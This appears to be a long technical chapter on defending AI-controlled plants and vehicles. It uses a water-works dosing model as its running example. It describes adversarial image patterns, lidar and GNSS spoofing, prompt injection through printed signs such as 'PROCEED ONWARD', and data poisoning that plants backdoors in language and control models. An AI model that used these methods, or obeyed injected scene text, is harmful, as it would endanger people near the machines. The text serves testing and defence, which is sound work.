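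Engineers often draw such calculations as a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its causes through "and" and "or" gates. The faults go under an "and" gate, since an accident needs both the demand and the failed protection. The combined attack goes under an "or" gate above that one, as an alternative cause. An attack tree breaks down an attacker's goal in the same way, and *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) surveys methods for combining the two kinds of tree.

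### Rating attacks when nobody knows the odds

Many engineers would object that the 0.01 is invented. A failure rate comes from many similar parts wearing out under similar conditions. Attackers choose their targets and learn from each other, and when someone publishes a weakness, the odds of an attack change at once for every plant with the same equipment. Bloomfield and colleagues add that security measures weaken over the years as attackers improve, so an estimate made at commissioning would go out of date. They also expect it to be hard to show that security risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual British test. The test requires an owner to weigh the cost of a measure against the risk it removes, which is hard to do without a figure for that risk.

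The objection is valid for precise figures, but declining to estimate does not avoid the problem. The owners in the Croatian interviews who think an attack is improbable are also relying on an estimate that is convenient for them.

One alternative is to calculate how small the attack probability would have to be before attacks stopped mattering. In the example, attacks cause as many accidents as faults do if the combined attack succeeds once in 2,000 years. An owner who wants to ignore attackers would have to justify a figure well below that, and no record of attacks on industrial plants is long enough to support one. The owner should put the protection out of the attacker's reach whether the true figure is 0.001 or 0.1.

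Designers can also leave out probability, assume that an attacker with a stated level of access will succeed, and check whether people would still be safe. This resembles the "design basis" that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, meaning the threats and events that a system has to withstand. The approach is weak against anything beyond the design basis, including attacks that nobody has thought of, so designers need to review their assumptions regularly.

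Car makers commonly rate how feasible an attack is using criteria such as the time, expertise and equipment it takes. *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026) proposes mapping these ratings and failure probabilities onto one risk matrix. It also modifies the classic priority number, which multiplies ratings from 1 to 10 for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*). Each measure from the other discipline (safety or security) receives a factor *C* between −1 and 1, and the corrected occurrence is *O* − *O* × Σ*C*, rounded down and kept between 1 and 10. With assumed numbers, an occurrence of 8 and one security measure with a factor of 0.25 give 8 − 2 = 6. If the measure interferes with a safety mechanism, its factor is negative and the rating rises.

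Armato and colleagues at Bosch derive the factors partly from how much of a chip's circuitry lies on the path of both a fault and an attack. This overlap is easier to check than a guess about attackers. The result is still a ranking, because a rating of 8 does not mean that an event happens twice as often as one rated 4. AI now supplies some of the expertise that feasibility ratings count, so the water-works table below rates attacks by access instead.

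### Conflicts between safety and security requirements

A security measure can support a safety requirement, be a precondition for it, be independent of it or conflict with it. The conflicts need the most attention. Software can help to find these conflicts, but people from the safety and security teams still have to resolve them. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) mentions a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a US guide to security risk assessment and automatically checks pairs of constraints for conflicts.

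Patching is the most familiar case. Suppose a manufacturer announces a weakness in the controller that runs a plant's safety functions, and attackers are already exploiting it. The security team wants to install the update this week. The safety team has evidence only for the old version, and repeating the tests and certification may take months. Their caution is justified, because even after a small change it can be hard to show that a digital device is still equivalent to the one evaluated. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that a fix to an AI system can introduce new safety risks or different vulnerabilities, and that training a model to withstand attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Retraining can change a model's output for any input, so even a narrow fix calls for a full retest.

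The safety and security teams could both accept a requirement that, within seven days (an assumed figure) of a weakness being announced, the plant either installs a tested update or closes every route by which an attacker could reach the weakness. Closing the routes gives the safety team time to test the update, but the closure needs an end date, or the update may never be installed.

Authentication conflicts with emergency access. In an emergency, an operator must be able to stop a machine without first logging in, but a saboteur could also use a stop command that anyone can send over the network. Intruders can also set passwords to lock out the defenders, as they did on the PLCs at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. A reasonable compromise is to require a login for anything that weakens protection, such as raising a limit or bypassing a trip, but not for an emergency stop at the machine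 itself, which only someone on site could misuse.

This compromise assumes that stopping is safe. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* discusses a vehicle that an attacker could make brake at the wrong moment, such as in the middle of a junction. Safety engineers tolerate some unnecessary stops because faults cause them rarely and at random, but an attacker can cause them repeatedly and choose when. Making the shutdown harder to trigger would weaken it against real faults, so the requirement should instead specify how long the system can remain in its safe state before a new hazard arises, and how soon staff must be able to get it running again.

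### The result for the water works

Besides too much or too little of the chemical, a long interruption of the supply is a hazard, because hospitals and fire crews need water. We assume that a tank of treated water can supply customers for six hours, and all times in the table are also assumptions. Priority is high if no automatic protection outside the attacker's reach would prevent any of the harm, and medium if such protection would prevent at least part of it.

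| Hazard | Unsafe command | Attack route | Automatic protection left | Priority | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much chemical | The PLC runs the pump too fast | An opportunist commands an exposed PLC, or a model manipulator falsifies the model's inputs | The trip | Medium | Whatever setting the PLC receives, the pump stops before water above the limit reaches customers |
| Too much chemical | The trip fails to stop the pump | An attacker on the protection alters the trip or its sensor reading, then raises the dose | None | High | Nobody can change the trip's logic, limit or readings over a network |
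| Too little chemical | The model keeps the dose too low | A model manipulator shifts the water-quality readings slightly each day | None; the detector may raise an alarm | High | Staff learn of a low concentration within 30 minutes, even if every value on the plant network is false |
| Too little chemical, or no supply | The trip stops the pump at a time the attacker chooses | An opportunist runs the pump at full speed until the trip acts, again and again | None | High | Untreated water never flows to customers while the pump is stopped, and staff can restart treatment within six hours |
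| Too much or too little chemical | A new setting arrives too late | A saboteur blocks messages from the model while the flow changes | The trip, for too much only | Medium | The dose stays within safe limits for at least an hour without new settings from the model |
| Any of these, unnoticed | Operators do not step in | A saboteur blocks alarms and replays old readings on the screens | None against too little chemical | High | Staff find out within 15 minutes, by a route outside the plant network, that alarms or readings have stopped being genuine |

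The repeated stops are easy to overlook because the trip works as intended each time. The attacker does not need to tamper with the trip or know much about it. Safety analysts would count each stop as a success, and security analysts who looked only for tampering would find nothing wrong.

Several rows become worse in combination. A saboteur who replays old readings can also keep the dose too low, so the teams should test the requirements for the low dose and for the replayed readings together. The ban on changing the trip over a network means a technician has to visit the cabinet for every update, and the seven-day limit for patches must allow for that. The safety team may accept the delay more readily than the security team, but both can see the benefit in the earlier calculation, where keeping the attacker away from the protection reduced accidents from one in 95 years to one in 1,800.

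The table is valid only for the connections and equipment that the teams examined. If a supplier later asks for remote access to the dosing model, or the works connects the trip's sensor to the plant network to save a cable, the teams need to review the affected rows again before anyone makes the change.

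## Testing AI perception against manipulated inputs

The hazard table for the water works includes attacks that falsify a model's inputs. To test a model against these attacks, developers have to search for harmful inputs as an attacker would. Researchers have studied this search most closely for cameras and other sensors on vehicles and drones.

### How an adversarial input works

A perception model turns an image into scores, for example one for each type of traffic sign. During training, developers adjust the model's internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss grows. If *x* is the original image, *y* the correct answer, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *δ* the change, the attacker's problem is:

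maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no pixel changing by more than *ε*

The limit *ε* keeps the change hard to notice. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

Random changes would rarely solve this problem, because an image can have a million pixels. The gradient makes the search far shorter. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, and a computer can calculate all of these rates in a single pass. The simplest method changes every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

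A simplified model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts each pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by 0.02, a hundred times less. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail under attack. With ten sensor readings instead of 10,000 pixels, as in the dosing model, the attack moves the score only about three times as far as noise does. Real networks are not simple sums, and Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, note that there is no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial changes work on them.

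Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's weights, and an attack that uses them is called a "white-box" attack. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker lacks the weights but can build or download a substitute model for the same task, design the pattern on it, and hope the pattern also fools the target. This method, called transfer, is unreliable, but it is the usual way to attack a commercial product whose design is secret. Developers testing their own model have the weights, so they can test against both kinds of attack.

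A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Attackers allow for this by using expectation over transformation. They apply random changes of size, angle and brightness (*t*) to the image and maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*) over these changes. The pattern usually has to be bolder than one for a digital file, which makes it easier for people to spot. Ji and colleagues try to make it less noticeable by confining it to the edge of a traffic sign, and report success rates of up to 90% against sign-recognition models.

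That 90% comes from a component test, in which testers give the model a manipulated input and check only its output. In a system test, the model's output controls a machine, and testers check what the machine does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which puts patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts, includes both kinds but runs the system test in simulation because a real one could injure someone.

### Four cars and 30 combinations

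In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from the best-selling brands in the US, and did not disclose which results belong to which car. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera (RP2, SIB and FTE), all of which had already transferred between research models.

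Pairing each method with two substitute models gave six sticker patterns per type of sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), which made five functions to test and 30 combinations of function and pattern. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the sign correctly in all 15 runs with unaltered signs.

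| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and there the attack worked in all three runs. The published success rates did not predict these results. FTE, which had the highest published rate, failed on every car, while RP2, which had the lowest, produced one of the two successes.

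Wang and colleagues think more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the three runs of each combination always agreed. That is optimistic for any single combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. The 84 runs without effect are better evidence about the whole set of combinations, although neither the cars nor the patterns were a random sample. The study also measured only what the cars displayed, not whether they would brake.

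### Why false signs are easier than hidden ones

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed, which the researchers call spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

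With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent detection during the whole approach, but one who wants the car to accept a false sign needs only a single detection. Suppose a car has ten moments at which it could detect a sign, and an attack has a 0.5 chance of working at each, independently of the others (assumed numbers):

- Hiding a real sign has to work all ten times. The probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.
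- A false sign has to work at least once. The probability is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

A component test that averages over camera frames would give both attacks a 50% success rate. Assuming that the moments are independent exaggerates the contrast between the attacks, because a sticker that works at one moment will often work at the next, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed in half of the approaches.

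Wang and colleagues also give a general formula. They divide the distance *d* over which the car can detect the sign into *n* segments and measure the attack's success rate *f*ᵢ in each. A car travelling at speed *v* that needs *t* seconds to memorise a sign has *d*/(*vt*) chances to do so. The estimated success rates for the whole approach are then:

- hidden sign: the product of all *f*ᵢ, each raised to the power *d*/(*nvt*)
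- false sign: 1 minus the product of all (1 − *f*ᵢ), each raised to the same power

For white-box attacks on research models, this lowered the estimated success of hiding a stop sign from 57% to 7% with RP2, from 87% to 45% with SIB and from 48% to 5% with FTE. SIB can also produce false signs. Its average success per frame was about three times higher for hiding signs than for producing false ones, but the formula gave false signs the higher estimated success, at 88%. The researchers did not try false signs on the commercial cars, so the 6.67% does not measure what is probably the easier attack.

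The formula also suggests that driving slowly made the attacks more likely to fail. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack has an independent 80% chance of success in each second (both figures are assumed), the attack would keep the sign hidden throughout under 1% of slow approaches and over 40% of fast ones. Memory cannot fully explain the failed attacks either, because the one car without it resisted every pattern tested on it, and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

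### Altered objects and moving machines

Testing a perception model on its own can overstate the danger of an attack, because tracking, planning and control may correct the model's mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but did not affect how the complete driving system behaved.

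The error can also go the other way. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used a printed umbrella against drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by holding the box around the person in its camera image at a constant size. The pattern makes the tracking model settle on a small part of the umbrella. The box shrinks, as it would if the person were walking away, and the drone flies closer. Patterns transferred poorly between research models, and even the better of two designs scored only 13% on average. One of them nevertheless worked on all three commercial drones that the team bought, in ten flights each:

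| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 6 flights and within 6 m in 3; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 8 flights |

The score measured how much the box shrank in recorded video, but in flight even a moderate error brings the drone closer. With only ten flights, the six crashes are consistent with a true crash rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

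Attackers can also try to control a vehicle instead of crashing it. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a test vehicle to drive straight ahead and showed its camera a series of patterns on a phone screen. The vehicle steered left, right or straight according to the pattern shown, and it completed the whole sequence in both test environments.

### False signals to lidar, radar and satellite navigation

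Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker can send pulses that look like reflections from an object that is not there, or enough pulses to drown out the reflections from a real one. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did both from the roadside with a device that could aim at a moving car from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, with one recent lidar, the attack hid a pedestrian with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

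They also tested a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at about 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The equipment is expensive, and the team assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats this way of creating ghost objects.

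One result from the same study shows why tests need control runs. Against a lidar that checks whether returning pulses are its own, the attack's reported success rate at 60 km/h was 50% when the pedestrian was 20 to 30 metres away. But at that range the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack, so the 50% is little evidence that the attack had an effect.

Lidar attacks do not always need a transmitter. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can make obstacles appear or disappear in lidar data, with hazardous effects on Autoware. An attacker can imitate a radar's transmitted waveform to create false objects or change where real ones appear, but the signal weakens with distance and some of these attacks need precise control of the angle.

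Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and their countermeasures. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine several kinds of sensor, as most self-driving cars do. In these systems, a camera may still detect an object that the lidar has lost. Whether the other 55 attacks would fail against them is unknown, which is a serious gap in the evidence. Some attacks work by corrupting the sensor that the combined result depends on most.

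Satellite navigation is the one case here with a long record outside the laboratory. A receiver calculates its position from weak satellite signals, which jamming drowns out and spoofing replaces with forged ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 through September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. Because the first figure counts events and the second counts flights, they cannot be combined into a rate of attacks per flight.

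The US Government Accountability Office writes that spoofing and jamming have delayed flights and put safety at risk, and that the aviation regulator needs to do more (*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*). On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft in and around Dutch airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

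These incidents involve navigation receivers, and nothing suggests that anyone tried to deceive an AI model. EconoTimes links the growing exposure to military competition over radio frequencies, so many of the affected aircraft were probably not the intended targets. A self-driving vehicle or a drone could lose its position in the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that spoofing is usually accurate only to within metres, and that vehicles also use motion sensors, lidar and cameras to locate themselves. A slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden jump because each step may look like ordinary error.

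### Text in a scene that acts as an instruction

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Some experimental robots and vehicles use them to choose actions, so a printed sign can affect the model in the same way as the operator's instructions. Planting a sign to manipulate the model is a form of prompt injection, an attack that can also reach AI assistants through documents and data. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), for example, researchers try to redirect a robot arm with written notes in its workspace.

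In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle, so the right command was to stop. They also added a printed sign such as "PROCEED ONWARD". The table shows how often the model told the vehicle to go ahead.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

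In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision but still told the vehicle to proceed, citing the sign. These percentages count commands rather than actual collisions. In the team's simulated emergency landing, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs. After the team put a "Safe to land" sign on the other roof, the drone headed for that roof in 92% of runs.

Models newer than GPT-4o have shown the same weakness. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found that they still had difficulty distinguishing text in a scene from what the user wanted. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), signs misled a robotic vehicle in more than 80% of trials. They did so less often as the distance grew from one metre to five, though an attacker can compensate with larger letters.

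A model that ignored all text would resist these attacks, but it would also drive past genuine warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that turned right because of an advertisement and, when told to drive forward, ignored a "Road Closed" sign. Testers therefore need to use equal numbers of misleading and genuine signs, and count both the misleading signs the model follows and the genuine ones it ignores.

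### Does a rare success matter?

One view is that physical attacks are too impractical to worry about. Most combinations failed on the commercial cars, and many published attacks assume knowledge or precision that an outsider would not have. Complete systems can also block an attack by accident. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that makes a driving system predict that a parked car will move, which would fail on Baidu's Apollo software because it makes no such predictions for stationary objects. There are also simpler ways to hide a stop sign, such as covering it with a bag.

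The opposing view is that an attacker needs only one pattern that works. The 6.67% figure applies to an attacker who picks a car and a pattern at random. Someone who rents the same car first can try all six patterns and use one of the two that hide stop signs from it. Other cars with the same software are likely to fail in the same way, because a model's mistakes are systematic. Stickers can also be less conspicuous than a bag, and an attacker may be able to use a false sign without tampering with a real one.

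The low average is a good reason to be sceptical of published success rates, but it does not justify a safety case that assumes deception will never work. If attackers can practise on a copy of the system, designers should expect them to find an input that works eventually, so other parts of the system must prevent the resulting harm.

### A test plan

The plan below is for a vehicle or mobile robot. Component tests need few resources, so testers can use them to try many attacks and then run the strongest in system tests. Given the umbrella result, they should also include a few attacks that scored poorly.

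| Attack | Component test | System test | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden object or sign | White-box patterns and patterns from substitute models, over the full range of distance, angle and light | Printed patterns on a closed track, at normal speeds | The machine does not react in time |
| False object or sign | The same | The same | It brakes, turns or accepts the sign at any point in the approach |
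| False lidar or radar signals | Recorded data with objects added or removed | All sensors working together, first in simulation | It hits something, or brakes for nothing |
| False or missing satellite position | Recorded data with a loss, a jump and a slow drift | Simulated satellite signals in a shielded room | It leaves its permitted path without stopping or raising an alarm |
| Text in the scene | Matched sets of misleading and genuine signs | Printed signs on a closed track | It obeys a misleading sign or ignores a genuine one |

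A simple way to test manipulated text is to type it directly into the model's input, as *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) does. The paper describes its results as an upper bound because a camera sometimes misreads text. System tests can move from simulation to real hardware and then to a complete vehicle, and *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that supports all three.

A trial is one complete approach, flight or task. A thousand frames from a single approach count as one trial, because they share the same light, pattern and route. The numbers below are for 95% confidence and a single attack, with conditions drawn at random from those the claim covers.

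| Claim | Result needed |
|---|---|
| The attack can work | One harmful outcome that testers can reproduce |
| The attack causes the failure | For example, 5 failures in 5 trials with the attack and none in 5 without it, which would happen by chance once in 252 times |
| It works in less than half of approaches | No successes in 5 trials |
| It works in less than 10% | No successes in 29 trials, or one in 46 |
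| It works in less than 1% | No successes in 299 trials |
| The system resists attacks that nobody has tried | No number of trials is enough |

A team that tries 30 patterns and keeps the best should retest it in new trials, because the pattern's first score was partly luck. Three runs per sign took Wang and colleagues more than two hours per car, and they estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours. Track tests can therefore support claims of rates below 10%, but claims of rates below 1% usually depend on simulation, with enough real trials to check that the simulation is accurate.

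Testers can adapt the plan to the dosing model at the water works. Forged readings replace the stickers, and each trial is a full day of dosing in a simulated plant. The attack succeeds if the concentration leaves its safe range at any time that day, even if the average dose is correct.

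## Protecting training data, models, updates and AI assistants

In the tests described so far, the attacker could not change the model and had to search for an input it handles badly. An attacker with access to the model's training data, file or updates can build in a weakness and choose the input that triggers it. The table follows the dosing model at the water works from its first data to its disposal.

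| Stage | What an attacker could change | How it becomes a hazard | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Archived readings and doses | The model learns too low a dose for some kinds of water | Record the source of every batch, keep a copy that nobody can edit, compare with laboratory samples |
| Training | The training program or a downloaded base model | The dose is normal until a chosen trigger appears | Train on an isolated computer, and have a second person review changes |
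| Purchase | The supplier's model or its connection to the plant | All customers get the same flaw, or the connection becomes a way in | Component inventory, contract terms, no permanent inbound connection |
| Installation | The model file, or a setting such as the scale of a reading | A sound model gives wrong doses | Check the signature, then run stored inputs with known outputs |
| Update | The new version, by forging it or sending an old one | An untested model replaces the tested one | Signature and version checks, a full retest, a way back to the last good version |
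| Retirement | Nothing, but discarded equipment reveals the model | Attackers practise on it before attacking plants that still use it | Erase or destroy storage, cancel accounts and keys |

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as the sunglasses in the face-recognition example. To plant one, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. Training strengthens whatever predicts the outputs in the data, so the model learns to produce that output when the trigger is present. The model still learns its ordinary task from the other examples, so its performance on inputs without the trigger is barely affected.

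The added examples can even have correct labels, so a reviewer checking the labels would find nothing wrong. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) added a pattern of 250 laser points to cars in a lidar data set and left the label "car" in place. The trained detector treated the pattern as a sign of a car, and later classified pedestrians and cyclists as cars when they had the same pattern. They added the points by computer, so it is not known whether a real object would work as well.

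An attacker can poison a language model with very little altered data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes, the largest on over 20 times more text than the smallest. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. Training on more text therefore did not protect the larger models. The result may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested, or for behaviours that are harder to teach than gibberish.

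Two studies used systems closer to industrial equipment. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues altered five of the demonstrations used to teach two real robot arms to sort and pack parts (*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, 2026). Jean and Kuniyilh poisoned a fault detector for a simulated power grid, assuming the attacker could take part in its training (*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026).

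| Study | Altered training data | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the largest model's text | Gibberish | Normal text |
| Parsons and Li | 0.5% | 73% of marked objects misclassified | Close to normal |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 demonstrations (10%) | The arm dropped the part in 8 to 10 of 10 runs | Task completed in 8 to 10 of 10 runs |
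| Jean and Kuniyilh | 10% | Faults reported as normal | Accuracy of 0.84, against 0.87 for a clean model |

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) put a white patch on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network read patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without patches to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. At first the shapes of the digits were enough to predict the wrong labels, but with the clean images included, only the patch predicted them.

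This was a small network with a simple task, and nobody has shown the effect with plant data. Still, it suggests how an ordinary precaution could fail. The water works might train a trial model on a supplier's data, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding its own clean records. Checks should therefore cover the combined data. If staff record where each batch came from, they can also remove a suspect batch and retrain the model.

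### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Suppose, for illustration, that the dosing model sets a dose every five minutes and its trigger is three readings that all end in the same two chosen digits. If the last digits are practically random, this happens by chance once in a million doses, or about once in ten years. A test on a full year of records covers 105,120 doses and has about a 10% chance of containing the trigger. Even if it did, one strange dose would barely change the error rate.

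A drop in ordinary accuracy is not a reliable warning either. Jean and Kuniyilh could see accuracy fall from 0.87 to 0.84 because they had a clean model for comparison, which a buyer usually lacks. Limits on speed or force would not have stopped the robot arms, because dropping a part is a permitted movement.

Some backdoors can also be set off by inputs that only partly resemble the trigger. In *BadDreamer* (2026), the trigger for a driving model was a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, and the attack succeeded in 86.2% of complete driving tests with that rider. A rider in blue set it off in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Testers who vary the scenes enough might notice that the model responds wrongly to riders. However, Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

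Testers can also examine the model itself for backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main detection methods from a multi-year US intelligence research programme. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, provided there are comparable models for reference. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find a pattern that activates a backdoor. It takes far more computing but scaled better to larger models. Both should be more practical for a dosing model with ten inputs than for a large language model, where Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete.

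Searches for backdoors also find weaknesses that nobody planted, such as a model's reliance on background grass to recognise cows. The origin of a weakness hardly matters for safety, because an attacker can exploit an accidental shortcut too. Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved. In the robot study, the attack still worked in three or four of five runs after retraining on a little clean data. If staff find a backdoor, it is safer to discard the model and train a new one on data of known origin.

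### Models that keep learning

A fixed dosing model gradually becomes less accurate as water quality changes with the seasons and sensors age. Letting the model learn from each day's readings could keep it accurate, but the safety evidence applies only to the version that engineers tested. A model that changes itself every night would need an impact assessment and new verification each time because, as the IET explains, conventional functional safety standards require both before a changed system returns to operation.

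Continuous learning also lets an attacker mistrain the model by imitating gradual drift. Suppose the works retrains nightly and rejects any version whose doses differ by more than 1% from those of the night before (all figures here are assumed). An attacker who falsifies the readings so that the dose falls by 0.5% a night always passes this check, and after 60 nights the dose is 26% too low. Comparing each new version with the one engineers originally approved, and allowing a difference of at most 5%, would raise an alarm on the eleventh night.

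That comparison would also flag a seasonal change, because slow tampering and seasonal change can look identical in the data. To tell them apart, staff need evidence an intruder cannot alter over the network, such as a water sample taken and analysed by hand. Slow tampering can also train an attack detector to accept an attack as normal.

CISA and its partners nevertheless advise operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. This is compatible with safety practice if engineers train a copy of the model outside the control loop, then test and approve it before it replaces the one in service. Operators give up some accuracy between updates, but they always know which version is setting the dose.

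### Bought-in AI

Many plants will buy their AI, sometimes as a feature of a device they wanted for other reasons. Some of these features need an internet connection. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask for a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components, and for details of where its models came from and where they run. When someone announces a weakness in a software library, the plant can use the inventory to check within minutes whether it uses that library. The inventory can't reveal whether a model contains a backdoor, so a buyer should also ask which base model and data sets the supplier used, and how it tested the result.

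The contract should require the supplier to report ordinary software weaknesses and any signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It should also give the operator the right to switch AI features off. That right is useful only if the plant can run without them. At the water works, the fallback could be a fixed table of doses for each flow rate, which staff practise using a few times a year. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills for manual operation.

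Suppliers often want plant data to train or improve their models, but the same data can help an attacker. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents stay useful for years, and measurements show how a plant behaves and when. If a supplier trains a model on this data, traces may remain in the model after everyone has deleted the original files. An attacker who steals a water works' records from a supplier could also build a copy of its dosing model and practise attacks on it. The contract should state which data leaves the plant, where it goes, and whether the supplier may train on it.

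The joint guidance recommends sending data only one way, out of the plant, so that the AI system has no permanent way in. This protects the plant's network but not the exported data, and model updates still have to enter by another route. Discarded equipment can leak the same information. The IET gives the example of an old version of a system appearing on eBay, which endangers every plant still using that version or a related one.

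### Signed models and updates

A digital signature lets a plant check that an update comes from its supplier and that nobody has changed it on the way. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The receiving device recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed.

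The signature has to cover everything that affects the output. If it covers only the model's weights, an attacker can change the dose by editing the scale of the water-quality reading in a separate settings file. It should also cover a version number, and the device should refuse older versions, since an old release with a known weakness still has a valid signature. Staff who need to return to an earlier version can authorise that on site.

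Even a correctly signed update needs a retest before it controls the pump, because a model with a backdoor can carry a valid signature. This can happen if the supplier trained the model on poisoned data, or if an intruder has stolen the supplier's secret key or can use its signing computer.

The mathematics behind digital signatures may also be broken while equipment that relies on them is still in use. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They still plan to move their own systems to these standards by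 mid-2027, years earlier than intended.

Replacing the algorithm that a controller uses to check updates is harder for a plant than for a software company, because controllers can stay in service for decades. Anyone who breaks the algorithm can sign a malicious update that the controller will accept. The controller can receive a new algorithm only through an update, which it checks with the old one, so the plant must replace the old algorithm before it is broken. Once it is broken, the plant can no longer trust updates sent over the network and has to send technicians to each device.

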